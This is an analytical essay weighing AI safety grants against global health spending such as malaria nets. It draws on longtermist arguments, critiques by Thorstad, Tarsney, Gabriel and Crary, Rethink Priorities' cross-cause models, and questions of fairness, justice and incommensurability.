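Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in what we do now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early statement of the argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He thought that very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the reachable universe, so every year of delay in settling it loses a great many good lives. He concluded that utilitarians should still put safety before speed, because extinction would lose all of a very long future, while a delay would lose only a small part of it.

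In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that far-future effects matter most in the most important decisions people now face. They initially assume that value is total welfare and that people should maximise its expected amount, but argue that their conclusion survives several changes to these assumptions. They also argue that the expected number of future people is vast and that we can influence how the future goes. Their benchmark for doing good in the near term is bed nets, which save a life for about every $4,000 spent.

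The smallest future in their table has the 100 trillion lives used above, a figure based on how long a typical mammal species lasts. Settling the solar system would allow 10^27 lives (a 1 followed by 27 zeros), and settling the Milky Way would allow 10^36. The largest figure, 10^45, assumes that conscious digital minds are possible.

Greaves and MacAskill use the average number of future people across all possible futures. They don't claim that the larger futures are likely, but the largest ones dominate the average. A 50% chance of no future people would only halve the average, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years would make it about 100 times larger than the smallest future in their table.

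The moral premise is that the importance of what happens doesn't depend on when it happens, as Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley hold in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. This rules out discounting a life merely because it comes later, but still allows discounting for the chance that the life never exists. Discounting for that chance matters a great deal to the comparison between AI safety and global health.

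Some philosophers accept that future people matter but think that adding happy people doesn't make the world better. On their view, we should improve the lives of whoever will exist, but nobody is wronged by never being born. The estimate then returns to about $25,000 per life, and bed nets come out ahead. Evidence about AI can't settle this disagreement.

Greaves and Tarsney point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments for longtermism, even if they succeed, establish only a minimal form of it. A donor could accept that the next dollar does most good in AI safety without accepting that society should reorganise its spending around the far future.

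### How later risks shrink the future

People who work on AI safety tend to think the risk of extinction is high. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that a high risk can make preventing extinction less valuable.

Thorstad starts with a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Let v be the value of a century of human life and r the chance of extinction in each century. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up the centuries gives:

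expected value of the future = v × (1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth nearly 1,000.

Suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r, and surviving it is worth v ÷ r, so the gain is f × v, which doesn't depend on r. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and removing all of it is worth only one century.

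In the donor's example, the cut in extinction risk is fixed at one basis point, so high risk lowers the value of the safety work more. With a 20% chance of extinction in every later century, the expected number of future lives falls from 100 trillion to 40 billion. The safety work then costs about $4,200 per life, and its lead over global health shrinks from 2,500 to 1 to 1.2 to 1. If the risk is 1% per century, the lead is 25 to 1.

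Thorstad also tries assumptions more favorable to longtermists. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth almost 50,000 centuries when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5 when it is 20%. Thorstad separately considers cutting the risk by 10% in every future century, which seems far beyond what a grant could do. At 20% risk per century, that is worth five-ninths of a century.

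### Will the danger pass?

The usual reply is that risk won't stay high. Ord and others, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, think humanity is in a "time of perils" because it acquired the means to destroy itself before learning to manage them. If we get through it, the risk might become very low and stay low.

The reply works if the dangerous period is short. *High risk, low reward* gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, assuming the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.01% per century afterwards. If the period lasts two centuries, the cut is worth 160 centuries. With 10 billion people per century, the donor's basis point would then cost about $2.50 per life, giving safety work a lead of 2,000 to 1. If the period lasts 20 centuries, the cut is worth three centuries and the lead is a little under 40 to 1. If it lasts 50 centuries, eventual safety adds almost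 nothing to the value of the cut, because humanity is very unlikely to survive that long.

Thorstad doubts the reasons people give for expecting the risk to fall so far. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how. Thorstad takes greater political unity as an example. If all countries united, a government that now serves 5% of the world's people would serve 20 times as many. For India and China, which each have more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold. The risk would have to fall by a far larger factor than either increase.

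The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in more detail that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a sensible society moves workers and research into safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments, but objects that consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's model, whereas most of the feared disasters come from new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. And countries may spend too little on safety, because each would prefer the others to pay.

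For lack of space, Thorstad sets aside the important argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority that can manage every other risk. Many people who work on AI safety expect something like this, so the objection is weakest when applied to AI risk, which is where the donor most needs it.

Longtermists can also reply that even a small chance of a time of perils can be enough to favor safety work. Suppose a donor is 99% confident that the risk will stay at 20% per century and gives a 1% chance to the two-century version of the time of perils. On average, safety work then costs about $235 per life saved, which makes it 21 times as cost-effective as global health.

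### Three mistakes in the sums

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, looks for errors in published calculations. One comes from a 2013 paper in which Bostrom imagined a billion people at a time living on Earth for a billion years, or 10^16 lives. Bostrom inferred that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (one in 100 million) is worth 100 million lives. The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that the reduction adds that much to humanity's chance of surviving the entire billion years. Even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires the risk in each century to be below about two in a million. Nobody knows how to reduce it that far, and we cannot influence most of those centuries.

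Another mistake is to forget the other ways humanity might die out. A 2017 paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion on biosecurity if it cut biological risk by 1%. In one of their three models, saving a year of life costs $18 to $50, compared with about $100 for the best global health programs. When Thorstad adds a 20% total risk of extinction per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending lowers the risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000.

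This version is probably too harsh, because it combines a very high total risk with a biological risk of at most 0.014% per century. Many people who believe the total risk is that high consider engineered pandemics one of the main dangers. But even with a total risk of 1%, this century's reduction costs $1,800 to $5,000 per year of life, which is well above the cost for global health, so the correction still matters.

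The third mistake Thorstad identifies is about population. Longtermists often assume that humanity will grow to fill the space it has, but birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries. Demographers Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at about 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. At 30 billion, the donor's safety work costs about $5,300 per life, slightly more than nets. Birth rates could recover, so a projection over many centuries is a weak basis for such a close result. But it shows that a donor can count every future person equally and still prefer nets.

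### Doubts about the danger from AI

All these calculations take the price of a basis point as given, though it depends on how dangerous AI is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) questions a leading argument for the danger. The argument is that money and influence help with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals might all seek power, and some might take it from humanity permanently.

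Thorstad objects that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it by every possible means. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank, because other things matter too. The argument works only if AI systems would pursue power even if that meant disempowering humanity. Examples of AI pursuing the wrong goal, such as a game-playing program that collected keys instead of opening chests, mostly involve simple systems, and their behavior falls far short of this.

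Thorstad does not think the mathematical results close the gap either. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in their model, keeping options open helps achieve most possible goals, and this usually means not being shut down. Thorstad replies that counting possible goals does little to show which goals training will produce.

Some of Thorstad's evidence is weak. GPT-4o, an older language model, refused when Thorstad asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. But an answer to a hypothetical question is a poor guide to what a much more capable system would do while working on a task. Thorstad also doesn't estimate the probability of disaster. The paper weakens one argument for a high estimate but gives no reason for any particular lower one.

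Thorstad thinks such doubts may make poverty, global health and climate change more attractive by comparison. How much more depends on assumptions about the future. If the doubts lower a donor's estimate of AI risk tenfold, and the same money still removes the same share of that risk, each basis point of risk reduction costs ten times as much. If later centuries each carry a 20% risk, nets then go from a near tie with safety work to a lead of about 8 to 1. If 100 trillion future people count in full, safety work still leads by 250 to 1.

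### How the effects of an action fade

A grant that prevents one disaster might not make a lasting difference. Humanity could die out soon afterwards from another cause, or another intelligent species might have taken humanity's place if the disaster had wiped it out. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Tarsney models both possibilities with a constant yearly chance, r, that something erases the grant's effect.

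Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Spending it on global health programs yields 10,000 years of healthy life. For spending on existential risk, Tarsney is deliberately pessimistic and assumes that if everyone on Earth worked only on survival for 1,000 years, they could raise the chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A million dollars pays for about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 in 100 trillion. The donor's price of $20 billion per basis point implies an effect 250,000 times as large.

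If humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion years of healthy life every year, the safety grant wins when:

(2 ÷ 100 trillion) × (6 billion ÷ r) > 10,000

This requires r to be below 0.0000012% a year, and Tarsney thinks it takes a lot of optimism to expect so little risk. But the threshold depends heavily on the pessimistic guess about the grant. If we use the donor's price instead, r only has to be below 0.3% a year, assuming humanity otherwise survives the first thousand years.

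Assumptions about space settlement also change the result. If people spread at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of time. Safety then comes out ahead if r is below 0.0135% a year, even with Tarsney's pessimistic guess, and in some ranges a tenfold fall in r makes the safety grant 10,000 times as valuable. Thorstad argues that settlers would take about a thousand years to fill a planet before moving on. This slower expansion lowers the threshold almost tenfold, and at Tarsney's original threshold the health grant would be 500 times as good as the safety grant.

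### Why the least likely model dominates

Nobody knows which of these models is right, so it seems natural to average them, which Tarsney does cautiously by giving each favourable assumption a small minimum probability. A one in 1,000 chance of space settlement, combined with a one in 1,000 chance that r is at most one in a million per year, makes the safety grant at least 47 times as good as the health grant. Tarsney then adds a one in a million chance that each star could support 10^25 happy lives at a time, an estimate from Bostrom's 2003 paper. This makes the safety grant at least 150 billion times as good, and nearly all of that advantage comes from the one in a trillion chance that all three assumptions are true.

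The models' results differ by more than their probabilities do, so a model that is a million times less likely than another still dominates the average if it assumes a billion times as many lives are at stake. If the average gives even a little probability to a civilisation that fills the galaxy, disagreements about malaria deaths or AI forecasts don't affect the result.

Many philosophers call it fanaticism to let a decision depend on absurdly small chances, and think that expected value reasoning goes wrong in such cases. Tarsney doesn't claim to know where to draw the line, but notes that the case for safety work may not be fanatical. If $1 million buys a one-in-10-million reduction in risk, and a large, stable future is more likely than not, the decision doesn't depend on chances that small.

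One remedy is to ignore very small probabilities, but the answer would then depend on how the budget was divided. At the donor's price, a $1 million grant has a one in 200 million chance of preventing extinction. A donor who ignores probabilities below one in a million would give the grant no value, although 20,000 such grants together would lower the risk by one basis point.

A donor with a sceptical prior decides, before looking at a calculation, how much better than nets another program is likely to be, then moves away from that guess only as far as the evidence justifies. Suppose the donor expects most programs to be within a factor of ten of nets, and thinks the AI calculation could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000. If the uncertainties follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, a calculated lead of 2,500 to 1 for AI shrinks to a median estimate of about 2 to 1. The average, which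 expected value uses, is still about 24 to 1, because a few very favourable cases pull it up.

A donor could also put a ceiling on value, so that additional lives count for less and less. If no future can be worth more than a trillion lives, a one in a million chance of settling the galaxy adds at most a million lives to the average instead of 10^30. The donor's safety work would still lead by about 25 to 1. But any ceiling is arbitrary, and once a future reaches it, doubling the number of people saved would add no value.

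### Two kinds of risk aversion

Whether risk aversion favours bed nets depends on which risk a donor wants to avoid. Some versions of decision theory give good outcomes less weight than their probability, for example by squaring it, so that a 50% chance counts as 25%.

A donor who worries about achieving nothing might square the probability of success, which reduces a one-basis-point chance of preventing extinction from 0.0001 to 0.00000001. With 100 trillion future people, the safety work then costs the equivalent of $20,000 per life. Bed nets are almost certain to work, so squaring barely changes their cost per life, and they lead by 4 to 1.

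If the donor worries about how the world turns out, the same rule instead increases safety work's lead. Suppose the work raises humanity's chance of survival from 97% to 97.01%. Squaring both numbers nearly doubles the value of the increase, so the lead grows from 2,500 to 1 to almost 5,000 to 1. Extinction is the worst outcome, so a donor who mainly wants to avoid the worst has more reason to prevent it.

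### Rethink Priorities' models

In November 2023, Rethink Priorities released its first cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, which let users change many of these disputed assumptions and compare projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Rethink Priorities called the model inadequate for definitive comparisons. One reader of its post noted that the length of the future and the speed of expansion dominated the results for existential risk.

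The model belonged to a series of studies that asked whether maximising expected value means putting existential risk above everything else. A technical report by Rethink Priorities examined when reducing existential risk should be a global priority by extending the kind of model Thorstad uses. *Causes and uncertainty*, Rethink Priorities' overview of the series, says it is hard to have much confidence in any one estimate of the value of reducing existential risk, because it is hard to be confident in any one scenario. The researchers also estimated how uncertainty grows with time, which gives a sceptical reader a reason to put less weight on longer-term estimates.

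In May 2026 Rethink Priorities began using a newer model to run a fund that divides donations among other funds, including GiveWell's and one for AI safety (Rethink Priorities, 2026). The model estimates each fund's effects in six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, and under eight attitudes to risk. Some discount optimistic scenarios, and others give extra weight to avoiding harm. The model then uses moral weights to convert years of life, income gains and animal suffering into a common unit.

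In the model, AI risk also lowers the value of other causes. Someone who expects a 25% chance of a near-term AI catastrophe takes 25% off the score of every fund that doesn't work on AI risk, since the catastrophe could wipe out what those funds achieve. In the donor's example, this would raise the cost of saving a life with nets to about $6,700 and reduce the nets' original lead from 5:1 to 3.75:1.

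Rethink Priorities agreed, in reply to a reader, that its results could depend on whether effects more than 500 years away get any weight at all. Any weight meaningfully above zero gives the funds for catastrophic risks very large scores. To limit this, the model uses 14 worldviews, some of which give the far future no weight, and combines their recommendations in nine ways, such as simulated bargaining. A worldview with trillions of expected future people therefore can't determine the whole budget just because its estimates are larger.

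The split therefore depends on how much influence each worldview gets. One commenter on Rethink Priorities' announcement worried about who makes such judgements, saying that half the research team had been strong advocates for animal welfare and that none seemed especially interested in global health. The organisation replied that the commenter had misidentified the main contributors and that the project's leader had started out in global health research. It also invited critics to say which of the published inputs were wrong.

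## What does the comparison show, and what does it leave out?

Rethink Priorities published its inputs, so it could ask its critics which ones were wrong. Putting AI safety and global health on one scale helps donors in other ways, but some important things can't be measured on it.

### What donors learn from it

A common scale shows how much good a grant's money would have done elsewhere. GiveWell (2026) estimates that the $427 million it directed in its 2025 accounting year will save 86,000 lives, or one for about every $5,000. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, runs on a $36 million grant. At GiveWell's average cost per life, that money would save about 7,200 lives. To save as many people now alive in expectation, the Redwood grant has to lower the chance of extinction by about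 one in 1.1 million.

The comparison can also draw attention to large risks that few people pay to reduce. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024. The AI experts' median forecast, a 3% chance of extinction by 2100, amounts to 240 million expected deaths, or more than 3 million a year if spread evenly. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 400,000 a year. Yet the AI safety field probably spends only $220 million to $400 million a year, based on the rough headcounts given earlier. Coefficient Giving alone has committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028 (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start AI safety projects, describes "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". The gap in spending is a good reason to investigate whether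 more money would help, though it doesn't prove that it would.

Donors easily overlook people who are far away or whom nobody can identify. Iason Gabriel points out in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics* that private giving in the United States exceeded $200 billion a year, more than all global development aid, and that only a tiny share reached the world's poorest people. About 95% of malaria deaths are in Africa, and three-quarters of those are of children under five. Nobody can tell which children bed nets saved, but on a common scale they count as much as a child whose photograph appears in a fundraising appeal.

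A shared calculation also helps people identify what they disagree about. Suppose two donors are considering a $10 million AI safety grant, and both think it would remove one part in 100,000 of the extinction risk from AI. One puts that risk at 3%, so the grant would save 2,400 lives in expectation. The other puts it at 0.38%, so the grant would save about 300. Spending the same money on malaria nets would save 2,000. The first donor should choose the grant and the second should choose nets, even though they care equally about children with malaria.

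Something similar happened at Coefficient Giving, whose leaders Alexander Berger and Otis Reid both supported giving more to GiveWell. Berger saw GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants as a modestly useful way to avoid relying on one set of assumptions. Reid thought the comparison of funding bars already accounted for this.

### The quality of the evidence

A figure of $5,000 per life doesn't show whether it comes from 23 trials or from a guess. Analysts can fix this fairly easily by printing a range beside each estimate. The middle half of GiveWell's results for nets in the DRC spans a factor of four, while Denkenberger's 2021 range for AI safety spans a factor of more than 600. The second range is itself a judgement, but a donor who sees both will at least know which estimate is less certain.

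Donors still have to decide how much the difference matters. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) accept ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones, as a reason to choose well-tested programs, but think that a person can also be rational without it. If they are right, a donor can reasonably prefer nets because the odds are better known, or give this no weight.

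They also warn that if everyone made the safe choice every time, health and income would always be chosen over causes such as ending child marriage. The same argument applies to disasters that have never happened, since strong evidence about them may arrive too late to be useful.

Gabriel thought that effective altruists relied too much on randomized trials, which can't test a national campaign or a change in the law. At the time, all but one of the charities that GiveWell and Giving What We Can rated highest treated neglected tropical diseases, for which there were many trials. Defenders of effective altruism can now point out that most of the money GiveWell directs goes outside its four top charities, and that Coefficient Giving pays for AI safety research that no trial could show to prevent extinction.

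### Who benefits

The $1 million grant for bed nets in Uganda and the research grant that matches it each save 200 lives in expectation. The nets raise the chance of survival by about 1 in 225 for each of 45,000 poor children. The research raises it by 1 in 40 million for everyone, and most people are much better off than those children.

Gabriel argues that this kind of difference can matter in itself. In one example, a donor can split money between two villages that have no contact with each other, or give it all to one and do slightly more good in total. In another, a program for literate men in cities raises total welfare more than a program for disabled people and illiterate widows in the countryside. Someone who only adds up welfare would pick the single village and the literate men. Many people think it unfair to leave one village with nothing, or to keep passing over those in greatest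 need because they cost more to help.

Defenders can reply that the extra welfare also goes to somebody. If concentrating the money saves one more child, a donor who splits it has to explain to that child's parents why equality between two unconnected villages mattered more. Some defenders also say that fairness is a matter for governments and needn't concern private donors. Gabriel finds these replies too confident, since total welfare may not be the right measure, and suggests using equality and need as tie-breakers when estimates are too close to rank the options. Estimates for nets and AI research are so uncertain that equality and need could decide many of the comparisons.

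A donor can also give extra weight to the worst-off. Suppose a death among the poorest tenth of the world's people counts three times as much as any other. Nets that protect only these people then score three times as high. The research scores only 1.2 times as high (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1), because an AI disaster would kill the poor along with everyone else. The nets' score therefore rises by a factor of 2.5 relative to the research's, which would reverse a close result but not a lead of 100 to 1 for the research.

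### Rights, justice and consent

Weights work less well for rights. Gabriel imagines a country where dangerous factories have lifted many people out of poverty and killed some of their workers. A campaign for safety laws would protect the workers but leave fewer jobs. Gabriel expects most effective altruists to refuse to fund it, whereas someone who believes in a right to safe working conditions wouldn't let higher incomes for many justify the deaths of a few. Gabriel proposes a rights audit, in which evaluators check whether a program they recommend seriously harms anyone, without having to convert the harm into units.

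Justice may also give donors a special duty to the global poor. *Being Good in a World of Uncertainty* considers people in rich countries who benefit from an unfair global order and from past conquest and colonialism. If they owe something to those who lost out, they can't fulfil that duty by doing a larger favour for someone else. The case for preventing extinction might, however, outweigh reasons to help the poor that rest on general kindness. A donor who accepts the duty could set money aside for it first and compare causes only for the rest.

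However, not all considerations of justice favour health grants. A family in Nigeria can refuse a bed net but has no say over the risks that AI companies in other countries take with its members' lives. If imposing such risks without consent is wrong, that is another reason to fund AI safety, and a count of expected deaths leaves it out too.

If the philosopher Alice Crary is right, adding weights or audits won't solve the problem. *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* objects to the idea that we can stand outside our own lives and judge neutrally which action does the most good. Crary holds that values are part of the social world and that people need a trained moral sensibility to recognise them. On this view, benevolence is one moral aim among others, such as giving people what they are owed. Someone who rightly pays a debt instead of helping a stranger hasn't done less good, so there is no single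 total for analysts to maximise.

Crary reports that defenders such as Jeff Sebo, Peter Singer and Brian Berkey treat much of the criticism as advice. They think effective altruists can assess social movements as well as single programs, drawing on history and political theory. Crary replies that this would still judge movements by their causal effects, even though such movements try to change the standards a society uses to judge things.

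Crary's argument seriously challenges the view that a ranking settles what a donor ought to do. It is a much weaker objection to treating expected deaths as one consideration among several. Crary accepts that helping others is often right, and a donor who has decided to help still needs to know how many people each grant would reach.

Crary also argues that effective altruists favour work whose results they can measure soon. Of eight farm animal groups that a charity evaluator recommended in 2019, six mainly sought better conditions within the industry and only two focused on replacing it. The criticism fits animal charities better than AI safety, which effective altruists fund despite having no way to measure its effect on extinction risk.

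### AI harms that kill few people

A scale of lives saved gives almost no weight to the harm AI can already do without killing anyone. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) gives the example of biased automated decisions that affect someone's job prospects, credit score or criminal record. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems, and other researchers objected that it put speculative dangers ahead of harms the industry was already causing.

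A broader unit can include some of them. Suppose biased software costs people 10% of their income for a year. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, each person loses about 0.152 of one of GiveWell's units. GiveWell assigns 127 units to a young child's death, so this loss to about 840 people counts as much as one such death (127 ÷ 0.152). But a wage lost to discrimination counts the same in this unit as a wage lost to bad weather, and many people think the discrimination is a wrong in itself.

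Agreeing on the probability of uncontrollable AI would settle only part of the dispute over the letter. According to Bristow and colleagues, researchers who focus on present harms generally think that probability is negligible, at least for now. They also tend to give priority to disadvantaged people, whereas those who focus on extinction mostly want to protect the greatest number.

The two groups still share concerns about competition between AI companies and the companies' lack of accountability, and they support many of the same policies. A grant for outside inspections of AI companies might reduce both discrimination and the risk of disaster, but an analyst who counted only extinction would miss any reduction in discrimination.

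### Political goods

In another of Gabriel's examples, a donor chooses between two national plans against HIV. One spends everything on condoms, and the other spends 10% on drugs for people who already have the virus. The first saves more lives, yet most governments and affected populations have rejected plans that leave the sick untreated. Gabriel suggests that people value living in a society where they can hope for treatment. Analysts could include some of that value by asking people how much the hope is worth to them, as IDinsight did with deaths and income.

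The value of taking part in decisions is harder to measure. Gabriel imagines villagers who need clean water. Contractors would build a better system, but the villagers might maintain one they built themselves and learn skills they could use again. An evaluator who returned ten years later could measure those benefits, but not how much it mattered to the villagers to choose the project themselves.

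Funders sometimes pay for self-government. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched a $165 million fund to help poorer countries reorganise their health systems as aid falls (Coefficient Giving, 2026). Sierra Leone's health minister, Austin Demby, said of the change, "we intend to come out of it owning our systems outright." The fund may also save lives, but cost per life saved doesn't measure whether a country owns its health system.

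Some critics also worry about the habits of mind these calculations encourage. A count of malaria deaths makes each one look like a misfortune, even where children died because corrupt officials had drained the health budget. Donors who see themselves as rescuers may not think to ask the people they help what went wrong. Defenders can reply that charities have long raised money with pictures of helpless children, which surely encourage donors to see themselves this way more than a spreadsheet does. A donor who wants to fight corruption also needs to know which campaigns are likely to succeed.

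### Results that people produce together

GiveWell can estimate what the next thousand bed nets will do from what the last thousand did. Côté and Steuwer argue that this doesn't work for efforts that achieve little until they reach a tipping point. In China, footbinding lasted a thousand years and then ended within a generation, once a large enough minority of families had given it up. An evaluator who looked at the results just before that point would have concluded that the campaign against it was a waste of money. Much AI safety work could be like this, since a treaty or a safety standard may do little until enough countries or companies adopt it.

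Defenders have a good reply if they can put probabilities on the tipping point. Suppose a practice will end once some number of families between one and 1,000 have abandoned it, and every number is equally likely. Persuading a family then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the practice, so it is worth a thousandth of the benefit of ending it. Côté and Steuwer think donors usually know too little to make such estimates reliably. But estimates for AI safety already consist largely of guessed probabilities, and the tipping point would add one more.

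Dividing credit between donors is a separate problem. Suppose one donor can spend $1 million on research into a safety technique, and another can spend $1 million on a campaign to make companies use it. Together they would save 300 expected lives, but neither project achieves anything alone. If each donor assumes the other will go ahead, each appears to save 300 lives, which is more than the 200 that $1 million would save through nets. Yet the two grants would save only 300 lives in total, while spending the same $2 million on nets would save 400.

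The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this double counting. It credits each participant with the average of what they add across every order in which the participants could join. Here the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 300 lives, so each gets credit for 150, and both donors can see that nets are better. If the joint project would save 600 lives instead, each gets credit for 300 and the project is better. Yet two donors who each expect the other to back out would still choose nets, so they need to judge the project as a whole and agree to fund it together.

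People within effective altruism have noticed this problem too. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* argues that the movement's habit of asking what would have happened otherwise creates an avoidable bias against cooperation. Gabriel points out that a small donor's gift may only replace money that a large foundation would otherwise have given. That worry is more pressing now that Coefficient Giving has promised billions of dollars to programs GiveWell recommends, although Reid expects GiveWell to keep finding more good programs than it can fund.

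### How the two causes affect each other

A table that scores AI safety and global health separately leaves out how the future of AI could change the amount of good health grants do. A secondary reason for Coefficient Giving's $1 billion commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 was that transformative AI, if people manage it safely, could make the world far richer and reduce the need for health giving. Berger and Reid differ on when they expect such AI might arrive, but Coefficient Giving generally sees the possible drop in need as a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner.

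The more likely AI is to make nets unnecessary, the stronger the reason to buy them now. Suppose a donor could spend $10 million on nets now and save 2,000 lives, or invest it for ten years at 5% and save about 3,260 at today's prices. If there is a 50% chance that AI will have made the nets unnecessary by then, waiting saves only about 1,630 lives on average. Spending now is better if that chance is above about 39%, and possibly at lower odds too, because saving a life will probably cost more once other donors have paid for the cheapest opportunities.

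AI could also make poorer countries need more help. Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for proposals, offered $10 million to $30 million for work on this and other possibilities short of catastrophe. In one scenario, AI compresses decades of medical progress into a few years, and the difficulty becomes getting new treatments approved and delivered. In another, AI takes over call-centre and software work that poorer countries sell abroad, so their governments collect less tax from wages and have less to spend on health.

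The call also invited research on whether funders should change the weight they give to health relative to income. If they did, the moral weights behind GiveWell's and Coefficient Giving's scores would depend on forecasts about AI. A separate table for each cause would leave out this dependence and the reason to spend on health sooner. An analyst could capture much of what is missing by scoring both kinds of grant under the same few scenarios, as Rethink Priorities does when it lowers the scores of other causes to account for a possible AI catastrophe.

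The causes are also linked through their funding. Coefficient Giving says much of its expected future funding depends on very volatile assets. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the wealth of funders such as Dustin Moskovitz is heavily exposed to AI, so a crash in the value of AI companies could cut the budgets for safety research and bed nets together. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

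Some health funders are also funding AI. The Gates Foundation is putting at least $1 billion over two years into AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers, Bishop (2026) reports in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*. The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, said these tools could not make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

### One comparison, shown two ways

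In 2026 Coefficient Giving funded a $62.6 million grant for net campaigns in four Nigerian states. Reid reports that it pays for more than 16 million nets to protect over 27 million people. At GiveWell's average of $5,500 per life, the nets would save about 11,400 lives. If reducing extinction risk by one basis point costs $1 billion, spending the same amount on AI safety would save about 50,000 expected lives, or 4.4 times as many.

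The profile below uses the same assumptions. The spread of its ranges comes from GiveWell's estimate for the DRC and Denkenberger's 2021 range for AI safety, so the ranges are only rough guides.

| Measure | Nets in Nigeria | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 11,400 | 50,000 |
| Rough range | 5,700 to 22,800 | 4,000 to 2.5 million, or a net loss of life |
| Chance of success | Almost certain to save many lives | About 1 in 160,000 of preventing extinction |
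| People who benefit | 27 million people in four Nigerian states | Everyone alive |
| Average fall in each person's risk of death | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 160,000 |
| Main basis for the estimate | Trials and surveys | Judgement |
| When an error might come to light | Within a few years | Perhaps never |

The ratio shows the decision-maker which grant to choose if the inputs are right and only the number of lives matters. It also shows the margin for error, since the nets are the better choice if the AI safety work is less than 1/4.4 as effective as assumed.

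The profile shows that an error of that size is well within the range for AI safety. It also shows that the AI money will almost certainly not be what prevents extinction, and that the nets give each person they protect a much larger benefit. A decision-maker who cares about the worst-off, or who must show results within three years, might reasonably choose the nets.

But the profile has no rule for weighing its rows, so people can stress whichever row favours the grant they already preferred. They could overturn the ratio only by naming an input and saying what its value should be.

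## Can a funder divide money between causes without a common scale?

A funder that compares the Nigerian nets with the AI safety work row by row, without adding the rows together, still has to decide how many dollars each should get. Coefficient Giving has faced this decision for a decade. It thinks it can divide its money without saying how much AI safety work is worth as much as saving one child from malaria. Critics reply that anyone can calculate that amount from its budget.

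### Choosing between options that nobody can rank

Joseph Raz thought that a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist could be incommensurable in the stronger sense, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. He thought a person could still choose rationally between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the good reasons for each career are enough to justify choosing it.

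Ruth Chang thinks such options are "on a par", and that a choice between them needs more support than this because the options have to be comparable in some way. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang argues that they usually are. Chang imagines a long line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad one, each slightly worse than the one before in one aspect of creativity. Mozart is clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so those two can be compared. Chang thinks a tiny change in one aspect can't make two comparable artists impossible to compare, so Mozart must also be comparable with Michelangelo, although neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative. The argument resembles the paradox in which removing hairs one by one seems to prove that nobody is bald, but Chang denies that it works the same way.

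Chang answers the objection that we only think neither option is better because we don't know enough. In Chang's example, someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and likes neither better. They would prefer a slightly more fragrant tea to the first tea, but not to the coffee. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation here, because nobody knows better than the drinker how the drinks taste to them.

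A donor choosing between bed nets and AI safety has no such authority. Chang insists that every comparison must be made in some respect, and here the result depends on which respect the donor chooses. If the donor counts only deaths among people now alive, the choice may be hard only because facts about AI are missing.

Suppose the donor learns that the research would lower the chance of extinction by exactly one in 40 million, which matches the 200 lives saved by nets. If only lives count, the grants are equal, and saving one more child with nets would make that grant better. But the donor may also care about helping the poorest, or about people not yet born. Then neither grant may seem better, even if the nets save one more child. More facts wouldn't help, so this is a real candidate for parity or incommensurability.

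The donor can still rule out many choices. If the research lowered the risk by one in 40 trillion, even a donor who counts 100 trillion future people would choose nets. If it lowered the risk by one in 4,000, saving 2 million lives in expectation, hardly anyone would choose nets. A funder without a common unit has to make difficult judgements only in the cases between these two.

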